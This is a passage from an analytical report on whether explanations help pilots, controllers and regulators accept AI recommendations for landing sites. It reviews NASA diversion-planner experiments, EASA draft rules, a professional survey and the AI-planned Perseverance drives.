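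The common factor may be whether a person can check the claim. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research in which being able to check a claim predicted reliance better than being given an explanation. A label drawn over the live picture, as in the earlier case of the pipes, is quick to check. The sentence "the site is flat and clear" takes more work to check, and the drone may land before the controller has finished. But pictures can mislead. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong, but misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text.

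Feedback may matter as much as the explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. Only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

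| Conditions with AI explanations | Results pooled | Team compared with the better of the two alone ($g$) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The interval for the gain with feedback includes zero, so there may be no gain. None of the experiments varied feedback alone, so the difference may have other causes, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. The negative figure compares the team with its better member, so it doesn't show that people would have done better without explanations.

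If feedback turns out to be the cause, controllers will get too little of it from ordinary flying. They rarely find out whether a site they rejected was safe, and when they accept a site they learn nothing about the alternatives. A simulator can show the true state of every site after each landing, so controllers could use it to learn which explanations tend to accompany bad recommendations.

Raees and Papangelis found that designs that make people think before accepting advice, or that offer a second opinion, improved reliance in the experiments that tested them. Explanations based on examples or on the importance of each input made no difference, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty. Each finding comes from a few studies at most. The participants were lay people in 20 of the 22 experiments, and in 7 the researchers only simulated the AI. Professionals may behave differently. Lee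 and See cite a study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did.

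## Experiments with pilots and operators

Several experiments on how professional pilots respond to an explained landing recommendation used the Emergency Landing Planner, which NASA developed to help airline pilots choose a runway when their aircraft is damaged. According to *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations* (Dao, Koltai and colleagues, 2015), the planner looks for routes that avoid terrain, dangerous weather and restricted airspace. It then estimates the risk of each option based on the flight to the airport, the approach, the runway and the emergency services nearby, and ranks the options by expected loss of life, including people on the ground.

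The original cockpit display had little room for reasons, so it showed two-letter codes beside each option, such as "CE" when the cloud base was close to the lowest allowed for the approach. In an early simulator test by Meuleau and colleagues, many pilots preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather and winds. Those who chose a worse option because of its longer runway tended to crash. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, suggest that these pilots might have chosen differently if the display had shown the risk.

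Dao and colleagues studied a later version, which ran at a ground station. Their 35 airline pilots acted as ground staff supporting a lone pilot in the air, and filled in questionnaires after a total of 210 trials. In 73% of trials, they said they understood why the planner had picked its top option, though Dao and colleagues note that this may reflect the pilots' experience more than the display. Many wanted better explanations. One complained that the planner "didn't tell me why it didn't take the closest airport". This pilot wanted a contrastive explanation, as did the reader of the King Air report who asked why Autoland hadn't chosen Grand Junction.

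The study can't show whether explanations affect acceptance, because its script required the pilots to eventually choose the top recommendation. Over 80% of them looked at one or more other airports first. Dao and colleagues interpret this as a fair degree of trust, since 43% of those pilots looked at only one alternative. But it could just as well mean that most pilots didn't trust the planner enough to accept its first choice unchecked.

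### When the planner lacked information

Ho and colleagues tested fuller explanations on 12 commercial pilots, using PowerPoint slides instead of a flight simulator and setting no time limit. Each pilot worked through six diversions in the Denver area, rating the safety of the possible airports and ranking them from first to fifth choice. For two of the diversions, the slides showed only basic data such as weather, runway length and airport facilities. For another two, they added a risk figure, the planner's estimate of the chance of landing at the first attempt. For the last two, they also included reasons, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing. The researchers explained to the pilots beforehand that a risk figure of 34% didn't mean a 66% chance of crashing, because a pilot who can't complete a landing can usually climb away and try again.

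Trust, measured by questionnaire, rose with the amount of explanation, with $F(2,22) = 4.92$. The $F$ statistic compares the differences between the displays with the variation that remains after allowing for each pilot's general level of trust. For three displays and 12 pilots, the probability of getting a value of at least $F$ by chance is

$$p = \left(1 + \frac{F}{11}\right)^{-11},$$

which is about 0.017 here. The only clear difference between two displays was between basic data and the full explanation. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons, and one said it helped catch something he would have missed.

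The pilots' safety ratings also moved closer to the planner's as the explanations became fuller. However, the slides colour-coded the risk figures on the same five-step scale the pilots had to use, so some pilots may have copied the planner's rating.

The rankings are more informative, because in three of the six diversions the pilots had important information that the planner lacked. In one, a passenger needed medical help, but this version of the planner didn't account for medical facilities. Its explanation could therefore be faithful to its calculation and still support the wrong airport. The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

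| Comparison of rankings | Basic data | Risk figure | Risk figure and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots and planner, same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilots and planner, planner lacked information | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Each pilot and the pilots' pooled ranking, planner lacked information | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

When the planner had all the relevant facts, the risk figure brought the pilots' rankings closer to the planner's, though this effect was not quite statistically significant ($p$ about 0.07). The reasons made no further difference.

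In diversions where the planner lacked information, pilots should have departed from its ranking. But when they saw its reasons, they agreed with its ranking more and with the pilots' pooled ranking less. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing and caused over-trust. This is only a possibility, because each correlation in those diversions comes from only about 12 rankings and the rise in agreement could easily be chance ($p$ about 0.49). The pooled ranking is also a weak standard, because it came from the same pilots. The question still matters because the next experiment had no diversions of this kind.

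### The 2016 diversion experiment

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues reported a more realistic test in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (2016). It used a ground-based successor to the planner, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which applies the same method. Twelve airline pilots took part, all but one with more than 10,000 hours of flying. Each sat at a simulated ground station and, under time pressure, had to find a landing place for each of six aircraft at once. Each pilot completed six such scenarios and so made 36 diversions, for a total of 432.

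The planner recommended one runway for each aircraft. As in the earlier study, the display showed the recommendation with basic data alone, with a risk figure added, or with a risk figure and reasons added. The reasons covered the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing. Each pilot used each display in two scenarios, and the researchers varied the order. All three displays let the pilot call up the data behind the recommendation, as well as the planner's assessment of any other runway.

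The researchers also varied the risk. For half the aircraft in each scenario, the best option had an 80% to 100% chance of a successful landing at the first attempt. For the other half, it had a 40% to 65% chance.

Trust rose with the amount of explanation, as it had in 2014. It was lowest with basic data and highest with reasons ($F(2,22) = 4.39$, $p$ about 0.025). Because every pilot rated all three displays, some may have guessed what the researchers expected, which could have exaggerated the difference.

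The computer logs are better evidence of what the pilots did. They show how often a pilot checked the recommendation by opening the airport's weather broadcast or approach chart, and how often the pilot looked into another airport. Displaying the risk figure made a large difference to how often pilots did either, but adding reasons made almost no further difference, so the table combines the two displays that included the risk figure.

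| Pilot's action | Aircraft | Basic data only | Risk figure, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the recommendation | Low risk | 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked the recommendation | High risk | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked into another airport | Low risk | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked into another airport | High risk | 73% | 76–78% |

The falls in checking ($p = 0.015$) and in searches for alternatives for low-risk aircraft ($p = 0.018$) were statistically significant, but the small rise in searches for alternatives for high-risk aircraft was not.

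Pilots treated high-risk and low-risk aircraft almost alike without the risk figure, so they don't seem to have worked out the difference themselves. With the figure, they spent less time looking for alternatives when an aircraft already had a good option. This helps someone handling six emergencies at once, provided the figures are right.

The paper's abstract says that pilots accepted more recommendations when given more explanation, but the effect was not statistically significant ($p > 0.10$). Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of recommendations across the six combinations of display and risk, which left little room for improvement. The results section states that pilots accepted more recommendations for high-risk aircraft, but the discussion reports lower acceptance for high-risk aircraft (73–86%) than for low-risk ones (79–95%). The discussion is probably correct, because it fits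 the number of pilots who accepted every recommendation.

| Aircraft | Basic data only | Risk figure | Risk figure and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5 of 12 pilots | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| High risk | 5 of 12 pilots | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

For high-risk aircraft, only two pilots accepted every option when they saw the reasons, compared with six when they saw the risk figure alone. This may be chance, since a single rejection in six decisions removes a pilot from the count. If the effect is real, reading in detail why an option was bad made pilots more likely to reject it, even though the planner had found nothing better.

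### A planner that was always right by its own model

In all 432 diversions, the planner recommended the option that its own model rated best, so accepting the recommendation was always correct by that standard. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether explanations help pilots reject bad advice or make over-reliance worse.

The fall in checking could be good or bad, depending on how many errors the checks would have caught. If the planner is always right, checking less saves time and lets no errors through. But suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations for low-risk aircraft, 50 of them wrong, and a pilot who opens the weather broadcast or the chart catches 80% of the errors. If pilots check 62% of the recommendations, they accept about 25 wrong ones. If they check 31%, they accept about 38. The experiment measured how much less the pilots checked, but not how many errors their checks would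 have caught.

Sadler and colleagues found it striking that pilots seemed to believe the planner's risk figures but not its claim to have found the best airport. This may be because a pilot who reads that an aircraft has a 55% chance of landing at the first attempt learns that the option is poor, but not that the others are worse. To find that out, the pilot had to request an assessment of each alternative. A contrastive display, such as "55% here, 48% at the next best airport", might have made many of those requests unnecessary, but the researchers didn't test one.

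The study also had no display that showed reasons without the risk figure, so its results show only that reasons changed little once pilots already had the figure. In terms of Chen and colleagues' model of transparency, the prediction (level 3) affected pilots' checking, and adding the reasoning (level 2) had almost no further effect.

The ground operator's job in the experiment doesn't exist yet. Sadler and colleagues point out that a real operator would discuss each diversion with the aircraft's pilot and with air traffic controllers, who might notice an error the operator had missed.

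### Changing the planner's priorities

A later version of the planner showed the operator how much weight it gave each factor and let the operator change the weights. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, give the example of a medical emergency. When the operator selected this event, the planner gave more weight to medical facilities and time to arrival. It recommended Cheyenne over Denver. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne's airport was closer to a trauma centre, which was three nautical miles away. An operator who cared more about reaching the ground quickly could raise the weight on distance and run the planner again.

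This partly fixes the problem from the 2014 study, where the planner had no information about a passenger's illness and the pilot couldn't enter it. It also lets operators find counterfactual explanations for themselves. If Cheyenne still ranks first after an operator doubles the weight on distance, the operator knows the choice doesn't depend on a fine judgement about distance.

Four airline dispatchers and two pilots tried the station with and without the new features, monitoring up to 30 aircraft for 50 minutes each time. All six preferred the station with the features. On a scale from 1 to 9, their confidence in their own diversions averaged 7.8 with the features and 6.3 without ($p = 0.01$). Their answers to four other questions, about relying on the planner and the quality of its recommendations, did not differ significantly.

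The evidence is weak because only one of five results was significant and there were only six participants. The new features also included electronic checklists, so the weights may not have caused the gain in confidence. Both versions of the station displayed the planner's reasons, so the comparison does not measure the effect of showing them. The study does show that operators can like a display very much without being ready to depend on the system behind it, as one participant did who said the planner "needs some TLC to be trusted".

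### Spacecraft faults and air traffic control

Outside the diversion studies, there is some evidence that explanations help more when the system is uncertain. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, had people diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with the help of an AI agent called Daphne. Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words in one session, and gave numbers and a detailed justification in the other. Each session contained both clear and uncertain cases.

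People did worse when Daphne's diagnosis was uncertain, but the fuller explanations helped them especially in those cases. That makes sense, because someone who receives a near-certain diagnosis has little to gain from the details. This suggests that a landing system should explain more when two candidate sites are nearly tied than when one is clearly better.

Participants received the numbers and the justifications together, so the experiment can't show which helped. The 2016 diversion study suggests it could have been mostly the numbers. But diagnosing a fault means matching symptoms to causes, so a justification may be more useful there than in choosing between runways whose weather a pilot can look up.

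In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compare types of explanation in a changing simulated spaceflight task, assessing performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Measuring performance and preference separately is sensible because the two can differ. All 12 pilots in the 2014 NASA study preferred to be given reasons, yet in the 2016 study reasons barely changed what pilots checked.

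People with different amounts of experience may also want different explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* reports that heat maps shown with an AI system's output reduced controllers' mental workload. Less experienced controllers reported a greater impact and more willingness to adopt the system, while some experienced controllers preferred the AI without an explanation. The paper suggests that they may have been reluctant to engage with a system that disrupted their routines. Another possibility is that the heat maps showed them little they couldn't already see on the radar screen. Workload and willingness to adopt the system don't show whether controllers made better decisions, so the experienced controllers weren't necessarily wrong to prefer the AI without heat maps.

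### The US Army's display experiment

An explanation also takes up screen space and time to read. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested how this affected 24 US Army aviators. The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop computer: pressing buttons when lights came on, retuning a radio, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel levels. An automated assistant could take over any of the tasks when it estimated that the workload was too high. It scored about 80% on them, so handing over every task wasn't the best strategy.

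In half of the sessions, the researchers hid a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the assistant would step in or withdraw. They also varied whether the assistant suggested taking over a task or simply took it over.

The report's summary concludes that the panel increased workload, made multitasking and monitoring worse, and made it harder for the aviators to predict what would happen next. It recommends hiding such information by default and showing it selectively or on request. But the report's own averages were mostly better with the panel. The report lists the first two measures as negative numbers. The table reverses their sign, so higher is better in every row except the last.

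| Measure | Hidden, assistant takes over | Hidden, assistant suggests | Shown, assistant takes over | Shown, assistant suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score on the lights task | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Predicting what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Understanding the current situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Self-rated workload (lower is better) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

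With the panel shown, aviators did better at multitasking, monitoring the lights, and predicting events. They did worse only at understanding the current situation, mostly when the assistant took over tasks without their approval. They rated their workload about the same with and without the panel.

The statistical method may have caused the contradiction, because it merged ten measures into a few composite scores. The sign of such a score is arbitrary, so a significant difference shows that two conditions differ but not which is better. The researchers would have to check the original measures to find out. Unless the published averages are wrong, the experiment doesn't support hiding explanations to reduce workload.

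The findings on trust are more consistent. Showing the panel did not significantly affect the combined measures of trust, and didn't raise the aviators' ratings of how well they understood the assistant. Who decided to give the assistant the fuel task mattered more. When the assistant took over the task without asking, aviators spent 18% of their viewing time watching it with the panel hidden and 33% with the panel shown. When they had chosen to hand it over, they spent 12% and 14%. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra watching as distrust.

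If the same holds for landing, a system that proposes a site and waits for approval may gain more trust than one that diverts by itself and explains why. But no one chose a landing site in this experiment, and the tasks repeated so often that an aviator could watch the assistant succeed or fail dozens of times in ten minutes. A pilot may see an emergency diversion once in a career.

### From a hand-written planner to a learned model

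People wrote the risk calculation in NASA's planner, so it is not a learned model. The reasons on the display came from the parts of that calculation. If the display listed crosswind as a reason a runway was risky, crosswind had raised that runway's risk score. A Dutch experiment on choosing helicopter landing zones also used a tool that wasn't learned. It compared four interfaces with eight participants, none of them professionals, and had no significance tests, so any differences it found could be due to chance.

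These experiments therefore show how people respond to explanations that match the system's calculation, but not how pilots would respond to a saliency map or to a language model's sentence about a neural network's choice. Some of the results probably apply to those explanations too, because they depend on what the operator sees rather than on how the software produced it.

The risk figure had a worrying effect. Pilots did about half as much checking and searching when the display gave a high chance of success. A neural network's output can look like a probability and still be close to 1 for hazardous ground, as it was with Moghe and Zanetti's lunar network. A controller who saw "98% safe" beside such a site might well check it less, when it most needed checking. Before a company puts a learned model's confidence on a display, it should find out how often sites with a score of 98% are safe.

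Giving reasons raised trust in both NASA experiments, but a plausible reason that is unfaithful, meaning it played no part in the choice, might raise trust just as much. The pilots couldn't see inside the planner to check which reasons it had used. They could compare its stated reasons with the weather and the charts, but a reason can agree with both without having affected the choice, as with the network that picked lawns for their colour.

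The planner's reasons were also in terms that pilots already use, such as crosswind and cloud base. In an interview after the 2016 experiment, one pilot proposed a decision method that was effectively the same as the planner's. A network that scores images may use features without names, and a faithful explanation of them would probably be harder to read and less reassuring. The NASA pilots liked being given reasons, but they may not like explanations of that kind.

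Time also limits the comparison. The pilots in 2016 were busy, but they could open a weather broadcast, look at a chart and ask about another airport. A controller whose drone has a failing battery may not have time for any of this. The controller might then rely on the explanation without checking it, so errors in it would matter more.

Researchers could test most of these points by adding two conditions to the 2016 design. They could make one recommendation in ten wrong, for example by giving the planner an out-of-date weather report. They could also give some pilots the planner's actual reasons for each choice and others equally plausible reasons from a separate program. Recording where each aircraft landed would show whether the actual reasons help pilots catch the wrong recommendations, and whether the reasons from the separate program make them miss more.

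## What certifying bodies ask for, and other grounds for acceptance

A regulator must approve a landing system before pilots and controllers can decide whether to follow its advice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for systems that contain learned models. It plans to ask for explanations, along with test results, limits on use and human oversight.

### What is law and what is draft

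Under the DO-178C standard, makers of ordinary aircraft software trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains why this fails for a neural network. The network's behaviour comes from its training and weights, and no requirement specifies any of those weights. An engineer can test whether a drone avoids ponds but can't point to the parameters that implement "avoid ponds". Like deterministic software, a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, so the paper's contrast between the two is misleading. The difficulty is that nobody can work out from the requirements what the network will do with an untested input.

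EASA's first proposed rules for such systems, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, came out in November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), they prepare for AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. In statements to the trade press for Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA described several of the proposed conditions:

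- At first, AI may perform only functions of limited criticality.
- A safety-related model may not go on learning in service. Its maker has to retrain it offline and document the change.
- The organisation must define the conditions in which the system will operate, and show that the training and test data represent them.
- It must also set measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations, and keep records that investigators can trace.

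EASA's concept paper gives technical guidance on AI. EASA (2026) says the 2026 draft, Proposed Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules) and "advanced automation", in which the operator may be far away or absent.

| Document | Date | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Law, with duties that begin in stages |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
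| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Draft, consultation over |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft, comments closed on 12 August |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | Not on EASA's list of published work |

The AI Act is binding, but it affects aircraft mainly by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA still has to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. The second proposal is meant to do this by linking the general framework to existing regulations. EASA's terms of reference for the task list those on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and drone traffic, among others. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was still working on applying the framework to individual parts of aviation. ED-324, a technical standard that manufacturers could use, is also unfinished, with a target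 date of December 2026. Until these rules arrive, manufacturers have to satisfy the ordinary certification rules, which assume that somebody can trace the requirements.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was in the group that helped EASA develop the first proposal, alongside Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. That gave the FAA a say in the European draft but doesn't commit it to the same rules. Its treatment of Autoland suggests what it has accepted in practice for a system that appears to be hand-written. The FAA's notice to pilots covers how Autoland activates and what it can't do, but doesn't require the cockpit display to explain why it chose one airport over another.

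### Explanations for developers, operators and investigators

According to Mehmeti and colleagues, EASA distinguishes between explanations for developers building the system, for end users during operation, and for the organisations that govern and maintain it afterwards. Suppose again that a drone lands on a frozen pond and falls through. If its developers had known of the weakness, they would have wanted to find out which features made the network label ice as grass. A ranking of neurons could help them but would be useless to the controller, who needed to know before touchdown that the drone had identified the surface as grass. An investigator needs the recorded images, the scores of the other sites and the exact version of the model.

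In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says the information should cover the system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as suits "the safety and operational context". The paper doesn't specify a word count, screen format or time limit. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. EASA also told Halldale that operators should be able to understand a system's limits and intervene safely. Even an accurate explanation would therefore fail if a controller finished reading it after the last chance to abort.

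How useful an in-flight explanation can be depends on how much the system does by itself. EASA sorts AI into levels by how work is divided between the system and the person. The landing examples below are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example | Who could read an explanation in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a person gather information or decide | A planner ranks airports for a diversion | Pilot or dispatcher |
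| 2 | Acts under a person's oversight | A drone descends to its chosen site unless the controller stops it | Controller, if the descent is slow enough |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement at the time | A drone that has lost its radio link picks a site | Possibly nobody |

At Level 3 the operator is absent, so explanations can help only before or after the flight, and approval must rest on other evidence about how the system will behave. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 before 2035, and none before 2050 for systems that a person can't override.

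The September paper includes no test of whether an explanation is faithful, so regulators would need something like the deletion or editing tests from earlier sections to catch stated reasons that played no part in the choice.

### EASA's survey of aviation professionals

EASA also asked aviation professionals how they felt about AI. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers of 231 of them to a survey that closed in January 2024. About 80% worked in technical parts of the industry and 17% for national regulators. They read eight hypothetical scenarios and rated each from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance.

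The survey's best-known result, a mean of 4.4, is the average of the scores for comfort (4.58), trust (4.28) and acceptance (4.34), although EASA called it the professionals' acceptance of AI in a news item. Average scores differed more between scenarios than between the three questions.

| Scenario | Mean of the three ratings |
|---|---|
| Assigning airlines to airport terminals | 4.88 |
| Learning new skills to team with an AI system | 4.71 |
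| Assigning airline crew to flights | 4.56 |
| Supporting a pilot in a go-around | 4.46 |
| Recognising speech in voice communications | 4.43 |
| Assisting with maintenance | 4.36 |
| Monitoring a pilot's physiological data | 4.18 |
| Replacing air traffic controllers, who then lose their skills | Lowest of the eight (comfort 3.62) |

The go-around scenario comes closest to choosing a landing site. In a go-around the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, and the question was whether the AI could take over and start one automatically. Acceptance was 4.27, barely above the midpoint of 4. EASA circulated the survey among its AI community and online and required participants to have some link to AI, so they weren't a random sample. Three quarters worked directly with AI systems. Pilots in general might be more or less doubtful than the participants were.

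Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one scenario, although the report's summary gives the figure as two thirds. When people explained their objections, 30% of their points concerned the AI itself, including its performance and the limits of its use, and 28% concerned harm to the people working with it. Berlenga concludes that professionals expect AI to be transparent, explainable and reliable. The survey can't show how much explanation matters by itself, because nobody rated the same system with and without an explanation. Only 13% placed responsibility primarily on the end user, while 34% placed it on the organisation that deploys the system. An explanation meant to let a pilot take responsibility for the AI's choice may therefore give the pilot a responsibility that most of these professionals would place elsewhere.

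### The argument that acceptance requires explanation

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It wants people to remain the only decision-makers, and it wants everyone concerned to be able to examine how an AI system produces its outputs, especially after a failure. One can set out the reasoning behind such a position in five steps:

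1. A person who is responsible for a landing should accept a recommended site only with good reason to think it is safe.
2. Test results show how often the system is right, but not whether it is right this time.
3. To judge this case, the person must know why the system chose the site.
4. A learned model doesn't reveal this without an explanation.
5. Therefore the person should accept the site only with an explanation.

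The second step is sound within limits, because a controller looking at snow gets no warning from an average over grass and snow.

The third step is the weakest. An operator who can see a clear, level field on the video has a good reason to accept it, whether the network chose it for its flatness or its colour. Knowing why the system chose a site is only one way to judge it. The step is more convincing when the operator can't check the ground, as in fog or beyond the camera's view. But then the operator can't easily check the explanation either, and a plausible one may only make a bad site more acceptable, as may have happened in NASA's 2014 experiment.

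The first step also assumes a responsible person who decides at the time, which a planetary lander doesn't have.

A better version of the argument concerns certification instead of the individual landing. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares approving a system for its performance alone ("trust by performance") with approving it for performance and explainability together ("trust by understanding"). It argues that performance alone leaves engineers unsure where the results stop being valid, how the system fails, what biases it has and who is liable. Explanations let them find a fault before it causes an accident. For example, an engineer who discovered that a network was responding to the colour green would know to test it over algae as well as lawns.

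This supports asking developers for explanations, but not making every approval depend on one. Engineers might also find the same fault by testing the drone over many green surfaces, and post-hoc methods such as heat maps may not reveal it.

### Tests, limits, checks and a fallback

The rival view is that an organisation can accept a system it doesn't understand in detail if it has tested the system enough, keeps it within known conditions, checks its outputs independently and has a safe alternative when a check fails. People already accept many systems on this basis, as when a passenger boards an aircraft without knowing how its autopilot works.

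Testing is the easiest part to describe and often the hardest to complete. If a system has a probability $p$ of failing on each landing, the probability of $n$ landings without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below $p$, engineers need enough successes to make this 0.05 or less, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that a drone fails less than once in 1,000 landings takes about 3,000 landings without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. The landings must also resemble those the drone will make in service. If the maker retrains the model, the old results may no longer apply.

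Defined limits reduce the range of conditions engineers must test. A company might approve its drone only for daylight, dry ground and mown fields. The limits protect people only if the drone, or someone watching it, can tell when it is outside them. ECA warns that an AI system beyond its limits may stop answering or make up an answer without telling the user. Running the network repeatedly may flag some unfamiliar scenes, but not all.

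An independent check can lower the reliability required of the model. Suppose a network recommends a bad site in 1 case out of 100, and a separate lidar test misses 2% of bad sites. If the two errors are unrelated, the drone accepts a bad site in 1 case out of 5,000. But if dust degrades both the camera and lidar data, so that the lidar test misses half of the network's errors, the drone accepts a bad site in 1 case out of 200. Supporters of this approach must therefore show that the check is independent. This can require some understanding of why each part fails, so engineers may need explanations even if the operator does not.

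EASA accepts part of this reasoning for AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool itself may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that engineers can depend on it. If a safety-related task relies on unverified output, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This principle would suit software that drafts a flight plan better than a network that picks a landing site 40 seconds before touchdown, when there may be no time to verify its choice. EASA also warns that a human "in the loop" isn't enough without training, alerts, a way to override the system and a way to recover.

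The available fallbacks depend on the vehicle. An airliner can usually go around, and a rover can stop. A drone with a failing battery may have only bad alternatives, so a check that rejects its best site could force it to land at a worse one.

### The AI-planned drives on Mars

NASA accepted routes from a learned model in December 2025. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how JPL used Anthropic's Claude vision-language models to plan two drives. Claude analysed high-resolution orbital images and slope data from terrain models to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

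Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. NASA says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. But a simulation can predict only the hazards in its terrain data. If a rock was too small to appear in the orbital images and had not been added from other images, the virtual rover would have driven through the spot without trouble.

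Anthropic reports minor changes to the route, while NASA's account doesn't mention any. At one point the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The rover's drivers had ground-level images that showed the ripples more clearly, and they divided the route there more finely than the model had. Anthropic says the model hadn't seen those images, whereas NASA says the model used the same imagery and data as human planners. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless NASA meant only the orbital data. Anthropic has an interest in describing the corrections as minor, and neither organisation lists them all.

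Neither account says that engineers read the model's reasons, or that those reasons affected the decision to send the route. According to Anthropic, the model criticised and revised its own waypoints, so it may have written some reasoning. But the only correction with a published cause came from people comparing the route with ground-level images the model didn't have. An explanation based on the orbital images could have been entirely faithful and still left out what the ground-level images showed.

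The rover's onboard navigation system, ENav, also protected it during the drive. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how ENav maps the height of the ground from pairs of camera images and finds paths that are safe for the rover's shape. ENav has driven most of Perseverance's journey. It was a fairly independent check for rocks because it used close-up views that the route-planning model didn't have. It is probably a weaker check for sand, because a smooth surface can look safe and still make the wheels slip. The Spirit rover got stuck in sand in 2009 and was never freed.

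The demonstration did include explanation, but of ENav's choices. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows an animation, made from the second drive's data, of the paths the rover considered and the one it took. Rover planners use it to understand, after the drive, why ENav chose one path over the others, which is the kind of contrastive explanation an investigator would want.

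The drives are a good example of accepting a model's output because it was checked, but they are poor evidence of the model's reliability. By the formula above, two successes in two attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 78%. The drives also tested the whole process, including the engineers' corrections and ENav's steering, so a bad waypoint might not have caused a failure.

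The planners had hours to compare the route with other images, and the rover could stop if ENav found no safe path. A delivery drone making an emergency landing has neither the hours nor the option to stop. To accept the drone's choice of site on the same grounds, the company would need a second sensor that could check the site in seconds, and evidence from many test landings that this sensor detects the camera's errors.
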